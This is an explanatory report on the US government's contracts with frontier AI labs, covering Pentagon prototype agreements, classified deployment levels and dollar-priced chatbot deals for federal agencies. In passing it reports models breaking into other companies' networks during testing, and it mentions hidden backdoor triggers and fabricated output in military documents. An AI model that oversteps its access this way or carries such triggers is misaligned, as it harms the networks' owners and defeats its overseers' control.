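# Parallel national-security contracts between frontier AI labs and the US government

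## How the government buys AI, and what it means for a lab to be independent

Since 2025 the leading American AI companies have signed similar agreements with the US government. Some pay for military prototypes, some provide chatbots to civilian agencies for about a dollar, and others put AI models on classified networks. Other ties have developed alongside these purchases: federal help with data centres, proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies, and a joint accord with the White House. Each company signed its own contracts and competes hard with the others, but it is less clear whether they remain independent of the government and of each other. That depends a good deal on how the contracts work.

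### The sellers and the buyers

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Four matter most here. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. In June 2025 it combined its scattered public-sector work into one programme, OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025). Google makes the Gemini models and sold services to military and intelligence agencies for years before the present wave of deals. Anthropic makes Claude. In late 2024 it became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The youngest of the four is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok and has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Musk's companies had already won more than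 $38 billion in federal contracts.

The biggest buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the 2025 prototype agreements with all four labs. The Pentagon set up CDAO in 2022 by merging several older AI efforts.

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys common goods and services for federal agencies. It keeps a "schedule", a catalogue any agency can order from, and runs OneGov, a programme for buying software as one federal customer. Under OneGov, GSA (2025) offered ChatGPT to agencies for $1 per agency.

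The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, including Los Alamos, where scientists design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos was already an OpenAI partner by June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

### How the labs came to accept military work

Two of these companies used to restrict military work, at least in their published policies. Google's reluctance began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". Management declined to cancel, and Trope argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that it probably had no right to, but it did not seek a follow-on contract. In 2018 the chief executive,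 Sundar Pichai, published principles much narrower than the letter had asked for, which ruled out weapons designed to hurt people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google later detected corrosion on Navy ships, supported aircraft maintenance for the Air Force and took a share of a large CIA cloud contract.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. Google's blog post *Responsible AI* justified the change by saying that a global contest for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead it.

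OpenAI had loosened its rules a year earlier. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy still banned developing or using weapons but dropped the general ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted clearer rules and room for some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the old text forbade military use outright, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. The law permits a great deal of military activity, and the gap Khlaaf pointed to, between what a company forbids and what the law forbids, became the main dispute over contract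 terms two years later.

By July 2025, when xAI announced a government unit and its first Pentagon contract, such contracts were hardly taboo. Mathews wrote that Silicon Valley's reluctance to work with the Defense Department had fallen away.

### A contract outside the contract rules

The Pentagon's 2025 deals with the labs are other transaction agreements. The name comes from the statute, which provides for transactions "other than contracts and grants". These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs competition, pricing, accounting and disputes in ordinary federal purchases, so officials and the company negotiate nearly all the terms. Congress gave DARPA the power to make such agreements in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Pentagon, first for research, then for prototypes and production.

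An agreement usually begins with a Pentagon office describing a problem. Companies can reply with a short paper or a presentation instead of a full formal bid. The office picks one or more of them and negotiates terms. By law, a prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions, the easiest of which is that a "nontraditional" defence contractor takes part. That category is broad. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor. A prototype can also be a novel application of commercial technology for defence purposes, which would seem to cover fitting an existing AI model to military work.

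If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company production work without a new competition, through another such agreement or an ordinary contract. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists the requirements: the first award must have been competitive, the agreement must define success in advance, and the Pentagon must have announced that follow-on work was possible. As of late 2024, a prototype project above $500 million or follow-on production above $100 million also required notice to Congress and a written finding by Pentagon leaders that the work was essential to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Rivals therefore get their chance to compete at the start, when little is known about how the product will perform. A company that does well in the prototype can then gain a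 large customer without facing competitors, which is convenient for both sides but can also lead to lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that makes switching costly.

The government has decent reasons for working this way. Many technology firms avoid federal contracts because the contracts take too long, threaten the firm's intellectual property or require a special accounting system. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for the Pentagon's main software-buying route, and an executive order in April established a general preference for them. Annual commitments through these agreements had already grown from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the research nonprofit MITRE, recommends that Congress go further and let the Pentagon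 buy finished commercial products this way, without a prototype.

The case against these agreements is mostly about oversight. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototype agreements led to production. Of the 18 weapon programmes GAO examined, ten planned to return to ordinary contracts for production, which officials said gave them a better view of costs and less risk of overpaying. The Pentagon's own programme managers therefore seem to value the flexibility early on but think it can raise costs later.

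Trope explains that an ordinary defence contract obliges the company to keep working while a dispute with the government is pending. An agreement made outside the rulebook does not automatically include that obligation, so whether a lab may stop work, and on what grounds, depends on what the two sides agreed in writing.

Outsiders can seldom read the terms of these agreements. The journalist Jack Poulson reports that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the public site for federal awards (Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*). A second database did include them, but in late February 2026 its main website began sending visitors to a site that requires an account. Losing bidders can formally challenge an ordinary contract, which tends to make facts public, but their rights to challenge other transaction agreements are weaker and more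 confusing. Congress receives yearly reports on prototype agreements, but these summarize who took part and do not give the terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given no details of its newest AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems (Warren (2026)).

The best public evidence is the more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Officials blacked out much of the text, including descriptions of what the Pentagon later added to its orders, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Claims about what a lab did or did not concede, including the labs' own, therefore deserve some caution.

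Contract values are also easy to misread. A contract's ceiling is the most it may pay, while its obligation is the sum the government has legally committed so far. The company can count on only the obligation. The Pentagon's notice of its June 2025 agreement with OpenAI, reproduced by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, lists a value of $200,000,000, which headlines reported, and an obligation of $1,999,998.

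### Where a model may run

Signing a contract does not get a model onto a military network. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency, sets out the grades:

| Impact Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 5 | Unclassified information that needs strong protection, including unclassified national security systems |
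| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 | Absent from DISA's guide; in practice, the most highly classified systems |

Levels 2 and 4 cover less sensitive material, and there is no Level 1 or 3. GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models, runs on unclassified networks. Level 6 has much stricter requirements. The provider must run the service on infrastructure separate from everything else it operates, and only a company under contract to a federal department may offer it.

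For anything above Secret, DISA refers readers to the intelligence community's cloud services. Yet the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced deals with eight companies in May 2026, used the label "Level 7". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term".

Approval takes two steps. DISA first authorises a particular service, and then the military office that wants it accepts the remaining risk for its own use. At Level 4 and above, some part of the Pentagon has to sponsor the provider before the process can start. A service that runs on another company's cloud may lose its authorisation if that cloud loses its own. A lab in that position depends on the continued goodwill of the state and on the good standing of a cloud company that may be a competitor.

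### Many labs, one customer

Buying from several suppliers is usually sensible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having several suppliers gives the military a fallback if one product fails or one company withdraws, and makes lock-in less likely.

But people who worry about powerful AI want many labs for a different reason, as a check on the government. For example, a government that wanted to watch its own citizens on a vast scale once needed thousands of people, some of whom would have balked or talked. A capable model could do much of that work, which gives the company that supplies it some of the power to refuse that those people used to have. Several labs making their decisions separately provide several chances that someone might refuse, but there may in practice be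 none if all the labs depend on the same state.

Having many suppliers can also weaken each refusal, because a government with several options can go to another lab instead of bargaining with the one that refused. Warren accused the Pentagon of something close to this, writing that it appeared to be using deals with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic into accepting a contract term it had refused. So although a variety of suppliers protects the government from its suppliers, it does not necessarily protect anyone else from the government. That would require enough labs to refuse the same thing, or the lab that refuses to be hard to replace.

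Some people don't want labs to have this power, because a company's chief executive doesn't answer to voters and courts as an elected government does. Some of the labs' sharpest critics distrust them for similar reasons. Khlaaf, by 2026 chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting labs judge life-or-death risks was a "subversion of democratic processes". People who hold that view can still want the labs to be independent, since a state and its suppliers acting together are harder to check than either alone.

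A bloc here means a group of legally separate companies that acts as one body with the state on matters of state power, such as war, policing and surveillance. Companies would form a bloc if their decisions on these matters stopped varying, so that all of them supplied whatever the state wanted, regardless of what they had said beforehand. Sharing a customer is not enough, since the firms that sell the Army its boots do that without causing concern. Nor are identical contracts, since governments prefer standard terms. The state need not be in charge, and labs that shaped what it wanted could also form a bloc with it.

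Six questions help to tell whether this is happening, and they apply to every deal:

1. Who owns the lab?
2. How much of its income comes from the state?
3. Are the terms the same across labs?
4. Can a lab refuse a term and survive?
5. What information and staff pass between lab and state?
6. Do the labs still act against each other?

Some of these criteria are hard to apply. Income has to be measured by obligations and payments, since contract ceilings show little about what a lab receives. Even a lab that earns almost nothing from the government may fear it, because a government can hurt a company in ways unrelated to its purchases. To survive refusing the government, a lab must also keep its other customers, some of which will be Pentagon contractors with their own reasons to be careful. Rivalry is the hardest to judge, because a lab that takes a contract its competitor refused on principle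 is acting against that competitor but also helping the government get around the refusal.

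## The four Pentagon prototype agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, on 14 July. Each has a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's February 2026 deal to put its models on classified networks was an amendment to its 2025 agreement. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon while negotiating an amendment to its own.

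### Four awards in a month

OpenAI's award appeared on 16 June in the Pentagon's daily list of new contracts. According to the notice, the company would build prototypes for national-security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means running a large organisation, including its finance, personnel and purchasing. The next day an anonymous CDAO official promised similar partnerships with other labs within weeks. The official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* that the office needed "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI to make the armed forces more lethal and their offices more efficient.

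On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced all four awards, which it said were for developing "agentic AI workflows". An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gave the example of planning a holiday, where an ordinary chatbot can suggest an itinerary but an agent can also book the hotel with your credit card. The military had already tried agents on staff work. It severely restricted, but did not ban, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

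CDAO was already offering commercial models to headquarters staff and combatant commands through an Army platform, and to other parts of the Pentagon through its data systems. The new agreements added access to the labs' engineers and researchers, and CDAO hoped the labs would in turn learn what the military needed.

Nobody said exactly what the labs would build, and the labs' announcements emphasised different things. OpenAI wrote about health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. Anthropic planned prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on military data. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) advertised Google's AI chips, agent software and data centres. xAI offered its government customers custom models and engineers with security clearances.

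OpenAI talked about health care while the CDAO official talked about lethality, and the agreement covers both. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" and could involve any of the company's services. OpenAI's policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. CDAO's list of warfighting uses, drawn up the previous year, included weapons development and testing alongside logistics, planning and cyber operations, so trying every use on the list with OpenAI's models would have conflicted with those policies.

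The fourth award is hard to find in public records because the Pentagon made it to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* (2025) listed AIQ Phase beside Anthropic and Google. The four agreements have consecutive numbers, and the tracking site HigherGov has a page on each: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase. CDAO announced four awards, and three went to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so AIQ Phase's agreement must be xAI's.

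Reporters also disagreed about what kind of contract these were. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four labs would compete for task orders, which are separate jobs issued under a shared arrangement. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described contracts for an indefinite quantity of services, which the Pentagon would pay for as it ordered them. The Pentagon's notices, which are better evidence, describe four separate prototype agreements for fixed amounts. Under a task-order arrangement, the labs would have bid against each other for every job, whereas under these agreements each lab deals separately with CDAO.

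### What the labs agreed to do

These announcements were most of the public information about the agreements until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on contract documents it had obtained through a lawsuit, including the original agreements and later amendments. The stated aim, to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", could cover almost anything an armed force does, but the tasks are more specific.

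One early job was to find uses for the models. Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to identify where its technology could have the most impact and then build prototypes. OpenAI's spokesperson said the pilot would "scope" possible applications. The agreements also provide for case studies of present and likely future uses. The labs had an obvious interest in which uses the Pentagon chose, but the Pentagon would have struggled to make a sensible list by itself, because in mid-2025 few people outside the labs had much experience with agents.

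All four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon can give the labs test datasets for military uses, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs provide access to their best language models, brief officials on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Under its agreement, Google will "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI".

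This provision does more to bring the labs and the state together than anything else in the 2025 papers. Each lab sees some of the Pentagon's plans and advises on them. Having four advisers helps where their interests conflict. Google, for instance, would presumably object if it heard that OpenAI had told the Pentagon to standardise on ChatGPT. But all four gain if the Pentagon buys more frontier AI and buys it sooner, so their advice on that point may be no more varied than a single lab's.

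The clauses that The Intercept quoted connect each lab to the Pentagon but do not have the labs brief each other. The "tabletop exercises" could be an exception. In these exercises, participants talk or play through an imagined crisis to see what decisions they would face. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies agreed to take part with the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether the companies do so together. If they do, staff from rival labs would regularly work out how they would respond to a crisis with their shared customer present.

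Some of the wording is specific to Google. Under its agreement, the company briefs the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", which would normally be a job for intelligence agencies. Under another document, Google leads several seminars on the responsible deployment of AI. The other labs may have similar duties in the blacked-out passages. Those passages also cover the work added later, so outsiders can see that the projects grew but can't tell what the new work involves.

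The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs try to predict the dangers of their own future models. According to the contracts, the labs have experience of such forecasting and know what is coming next, so their forecasts could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This reasoning seems sound, if limited, since usually only a lab's own staff have seen its next model.

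Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, thinks this gives the companies a job that independent assessors should do. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. She said the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or "speculative 'existential' risks". She also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, which made her doubt that they should help design the safeguards.

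The labs do have a conflict of interest, since each has reason to play down dangers that would lose it a sale and to stress those that make its customer hurry. Khlaaf's suspicion of the particular risks is less convincing, because many researchers with nothing to sell also worry about arms races and about AI that humans cannot control. The break-ins could support either side. They reflect badly on the labs' competence, but the public learned of them because the labs disclosed them, and a customer would surely want to hear about such incidents early. The Pentagon could ask the labs for forecasts and have someone else check them, but the wording that The Intercept published requires the forecasts without mentioning a check.

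### Working closely with the military

Under all four contracts, the exchange is expected to lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The labs would repeatedly adjust their models as they learned how the models performed on military problems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies how big data and machine learning affect war, told The Intercept that the documents seemed to be the first to spell out this collaboration. She said engineers were "working in lockstep" with the military to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

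Goodfriend's account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together has good support. CDAO said from the start that it wanted the labs' talent, and some people already had ties to both sides. A few days before OpenAI's June award, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, joined an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national-security partnerships, had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to run both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command later became an OpenAI customer, and Poulson asked OpenAI what it had done about a possible conflict of interest but got no reply. None of this is improper in itself, and defence companies have hired former officials for generations. But it means that some of the people deciding what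 OpenAI will do for the military know it from the inside and probably sympathise with it.

The claim about surveillance, targeting and killing is harder to assess. The published wording includes "intelligence analysis", which can mean surveillance or choosing targets, but also translating foreign newspapers. The best evidence that the military uses frontier models for targeting comes from the war with Iran that began in February 2026. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in that war for purposes including "target identification". But that use may not have depended much on the prototype agreement. When Anthropic announced the agreement in July 2025, its models were already running on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts.

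Goodfriend also argues that the contracts undercut the labs' stated values. She said Anthropic and OpenAI have talked of firm red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after agreeing to build "autonomous systems" for the military. But an autonomous system could be a self-driving supply truck rather than a drone that chooses its own targets, so a lab can help with some autonomous systems and still consistently refuse to work on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said in 2025 that every use had to comply with its policies, which still banned weapons work.

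She is more convincing when she doubts how much such limits restrict the Pentagon. A company's own policy is a weak limit if the company can change it, as OpenAI and Google had both recently done. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement now rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer questions about their contracts.

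### Two million dollars each

According to the Pentagon's notices, the other three agreements started with the same obligation as OpenAI's, $1,999,998, which is 1% of the ceiling.

OpenAI's total has since risen by a dollar to $1,999,999, according to a HigherGov record last changed on 31 March 2026, and the end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The extra dollar looks like a formality that went with the extension. The sum's staying so low is more surprising, because OpenAI and the Pentagon expanded the agreement to classified networks in February. Perhaps the Pentagon pays for that work another way, or public records omit the payments. HigherGov's figures for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from about October 2025, so those labs may have received more since. The government's recorded commitments to the four labs total $7,999,993, out of a possible $800 million.

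HigherGov marks each agreement as 100% funded at about $2 million. The rest of the money has not been set aside, and CDAO would have to choose to spend it. Breaking Defense noted at the time that nothing guaranteed CDAO would use all its options.

OpenAI received a larger commitment from Cyber Command, which signed a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" in October 2025 and obligated the full $3.5 million immediately, according to HigherGov. Poulson, who brought the little-noticed contract to light in March 2026, described it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. It could therefore matter more to OpenAI's federal income than the contract that the press valued at $200 million.

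Even the ceilings are small beside the labs' other revenue. Each agreement lasts two years, so the full ceiling is $100 million a year and the obligated sum about $1 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The only recent figure for Anthropic comes from an investor who told the Financial Times in March 2026 that its annualized revenue had reached $19 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, as Poulson relayed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $96.43 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or about $386 billion annualized, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*.

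| Lab | Annual revenue | Full ceiling as a share | Sum obligated as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion (November 2026) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Anthropic | $19 billion (March 2026) | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $386 billion (mid-2025) | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The figures for Anthropic and Alphabet are old, and if their revenue has grown since, the true shares are smaller. At its present pace, OpenAI takes in $2 million about every twenty minutes and would take in $200 million in a day and a half. When it signed, its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, so the $200 million ceiling equaled about 2% of its annual revenue. The ceiling now equals about 0.4%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported growth of nearly 50% in a single quarter, an increase of roughly $3 billion, or about fifteen times the ceiling.

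xAI needs a different comparison. It belongs to SpaceX, and Musk's companies already had federal contracts worth billions of dollars, largely for work that has nothing to do with Grok. xAI's prototype agreement is a trifle beside them. Among the four, xAI is probably the lab whose owner has the most to lose from angering the government, but it would lose it in rockets and satellites. Musk had in fact fallen out publicly with President Trump shortly before the July award, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* noted, and xAI got its agreement anyway.

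None of these labs depends on CDAO's money, and on these figures investors would hardly notice if one gave up its prototype agreement. Such a small sum hardly explains why the labs signed. Two million dollars pays for few of a frontier lab's engineers, and the labs had agreed to provide prototypes, briefings, exercises and forecasts. They probably hoped the agreements would lead to something later. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". Officials also recorded all four awards as competed, which keeps that possibility open.

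The market beyond the prototypes is large. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026, and that its spending includes as much as $9 billion for data centres and computing. Much of its money for buying AI has so far gone to Palantir and to Anduril, which makes military drones. For a lab hoping to join them, the $2 million is something like a paid way into this market. The hope of future earnings can make a company eager to please a customer, and comparing a contract with the company's present revenue doesn't measure that incentive.

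### Testing and safety

When CDAO announced the awards, it did not say whether anyone had tested the four models for military use. When DefenseScoop asked, an official said the Pentagon would assess the models' "opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was following "risk management practices" throughout, but would not give details.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought this was a missed opportunity. He did not object to experiments ("Play around with it. That's great"), but he wanted CDAO to say plainly that it would work with the companies on testing. He thought nobody should rely on the models in operations until both the companies and the government had tested them. He said models might help write intelligence assessments or operational plans, and that making things up in those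 documents would have serious consequences.

Khlaaf was more critical, telling DefenseScoop that proper testing takes far longer than the Pentagon had allowed and that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. Based on the public evidence, she thought the four models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. She cited Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler after a change to its standing instructions by its developers, shortly before xAI received its award. She thought this showed that a company, or an enemy who infiltrated it, could push a model towards any opinions they chose.

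The Pentagon's answer is roughly that prototypes show whether something works. That is reasonable for many uses. If an agent fills in a purchasing form badly in a trial, someone can correct the form. Khlaaf replies that experiments can do harm too. If a lab trains a model on sensitive military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a commercial model that makes it misbehave only in certain situations. The first risk applies directly to Anthropic's agreement, since the company said it would fine-tune prototypes on the Pentagon's data. How serious the risk is depends on which data Anthropic used and who could query the resulting model, and neither side has published that.

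Shanahan also asked whether the labs had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. He said the government could do far more with the weights than with ordinary access. It could presumably run and alter a model without the company's help, so a company's refusal to cooperate would matter much less. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

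### The case for several suppliers

The Pentagon turned to commercial labs for mostly practical reasons. According to Breaking Defense, congressional reformers had pressed it for years to look beyond its traditional contractors for better and cheaper technology. The best AI models were commercial, and no defence contractor had anything comparable. OpenAI alone had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025, fifty times the combined ceiling of the four agreements. CDAO could let investors pay for the models and spend its own money on adapting them.

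The Pentagon also had good reason to choose more than one lab. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week — who's leading and what", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If the Pentagon had tied itself to a model that fell behind, its troops would have been stuck with a worse tool. Michael said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so his ranking deserves some suspicion, but the case for choosing several labs doesn't depend on it.

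Buying from four labs does little to address Khlaaf's objections, though. A second supplier helps if the first one fails in a way that somebody notices, but much less if all the models share a weakness, such as inventing facts. Four untested models are not obviously safer than one. More fundamentally, Khlaaf objects to private companies making decisions in war that belong to the state. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an Intercept article about a disputed contract draft, she said these include decisions about the safeguards that limit what a military can do with a model. Michael would probably agree with her about that. Unlike him, she wants independent testing before the military uses the models at all.

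After July 2025, the Pentagon had contracts with four competing labs, but for months it depended on one of them, Anthropic, for its most sensitive work. The other three reached agreements to deploy their models on the classified networks only in 2026. Michael later called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model there a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

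## AI for federal agencies at a dollar or less

About three weeks after the Pentagon announced its four prototype agreements, the same labs began offering their chatbots to the rest of the government for a dollar or less. OpenAI was first, on 6 August 2025, followed by Anthropic and Google later that month and xAI in September. All four sold through the General Services Administration's OneGov programme.

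| Lab and product | Price | Unit | Who could buy | First end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | Agency | Executive branch | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | Agency | All three branches | August 2026 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Agency | All federal agencies | September 2026 |
| xAI, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | Department, agency or bureau | All federal agencies | March 2027 |

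The end date of Google's offer is the least certain. GSA announced that the price was valid "through 2026", but by February 2026 it was telling buyers that the price would end in September. Other companies made similar offers. Perplexity, which sells an AI search tool, charged 25 cents per agency, and Microsoft gave away its Copilot assistant for the first year.

Anthropic's 2025 offer was a dollar per agency, although some later sources describe it as a dollar per user. When GSA announced the deal, it described the terms as "Access for $1 Per Agency" and promised every participating agency up to a year of Claude for that fee. The per-user figure appears in Will (2026), *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and in the August 2026 version of *OneGov IT*, GSA's list of current deals. That list has had the wrong unit before. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI's price as a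 dollar per user, although GSA and OpenAI had both announced a dollar per agency, and GSA had corrected this by August. Anthropic's price may have changed later, because the company was missing from the list for some months in 2026 and the "per user" label dates from after its return.

The AI companies earned very little from these deals. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). If every order was for one of the dollar deals, the companies' combined revenue was about $120.

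### Why sell at a loss

Labs pay for the computing power behind every chatbot answer. Before the dollar deal, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise from GSA's catalogue for $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year at that rate, compared with one dollar under the deal. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described the new price as "essentially no cost".

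The obvious motive is to get federal employees into the habit of using the labs' products. Someone who has spent a year drafting memos in ChatGPT and stores their projects there will probably want to keep using it when the price rises. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* compared the offers to free trials, which get a company past the slow federal purchasing process before it seeks larger contracts. It also suggested that a foothold in the agencies might matter less for this year's revenue than for the labs' long-term survival. That seems overstated for companies that now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, though a foothold is still valuable to them.

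The labs also learned how the government uses their products. xAI promised dedicated engineers to help agencies install Grok, and its cofounder Ross Nordeen told GSA that the company wanted "to deeply understand the needs of our government". Anthropic also offered technical support. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected the companies to base their renewal prices on what agencies had used during the promotion. A lab that knows which departments can't do without its product is in a good position to negotiate with them. Barbaccia hoped the usage figures would also make prices more transparent to the government.

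The deals may also improve the labs' standing with the administration. GSA presented all of them as support for the White House's AI Action Plan, and the companies' chief executives provided supportive quotes. Elon Musk, who had earlier fallen out with Trump, wrote that xAI's models were available to every agency thanks to "President Trump and his administration". Because Musk also sells the government rockets, this goodwill might be worth more to xAI than the subscriptions.

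The labs were plainly competing with each other, which probably explains some of the discounting. Once OpenAI charged a dollar, no competitor could easily ask for $191 per person, and xAI's offer let GSA advertise the "lowest price and longest duration to date". But only companies with a lot of investors' money, or a very profitable parent, can compete by giving their products away. *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) reported that Ask Sage, a smaller company that sells an AI platform, filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office on 15 August 2025 challenging OpenAI's deal. The price war made the frontier labs' products cheaper for agencies, but it could also leave agencies with fewer suppliers later.

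### Tillipman's warning

The best-known critic of these prices is Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University. In a March 2026 paper, Tillipman compares them to a shop's loss leaders, goods sold below cost to attract customers. Tillipman argues that a nominal price makes the purchase look exciting and nearly free of risk, so agencies adopt the tool quickly and with little bargaining. Over the following months, staff build it into their routines, and the agency loses some of its ability to do the work in other ways. When the promotion ends, Tillipman argues, the agency has to compare the new price with both a rival's price and the cost of undoing these changes. The supplier knows this, and the agency has little bargaining power left.

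Federal purchasing rules call this tactic "buying-in", in which a company bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss through later changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on work. Tillipman also looked at resellers' published prices and found that the normal price could be much higher than the promotional one. For most of the deals, the renewal terms were not public.

Tillipman distinguishes technical lock-in from behavioural lock-in. Technical lock-in means an agency can't easily leave a supplier because its data or other software works only with that supplier's product. Chatbots create relatively little of this, since anyone can type the same question into a different one. Behavioural lock-in means the agency could leave but its people don't want to. At a webinar that FedScoop covered, Tillipman said most people keep the tool they have because moving is "such a pain", and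 that losing the projects in a personal Claude account would be cause to weep.

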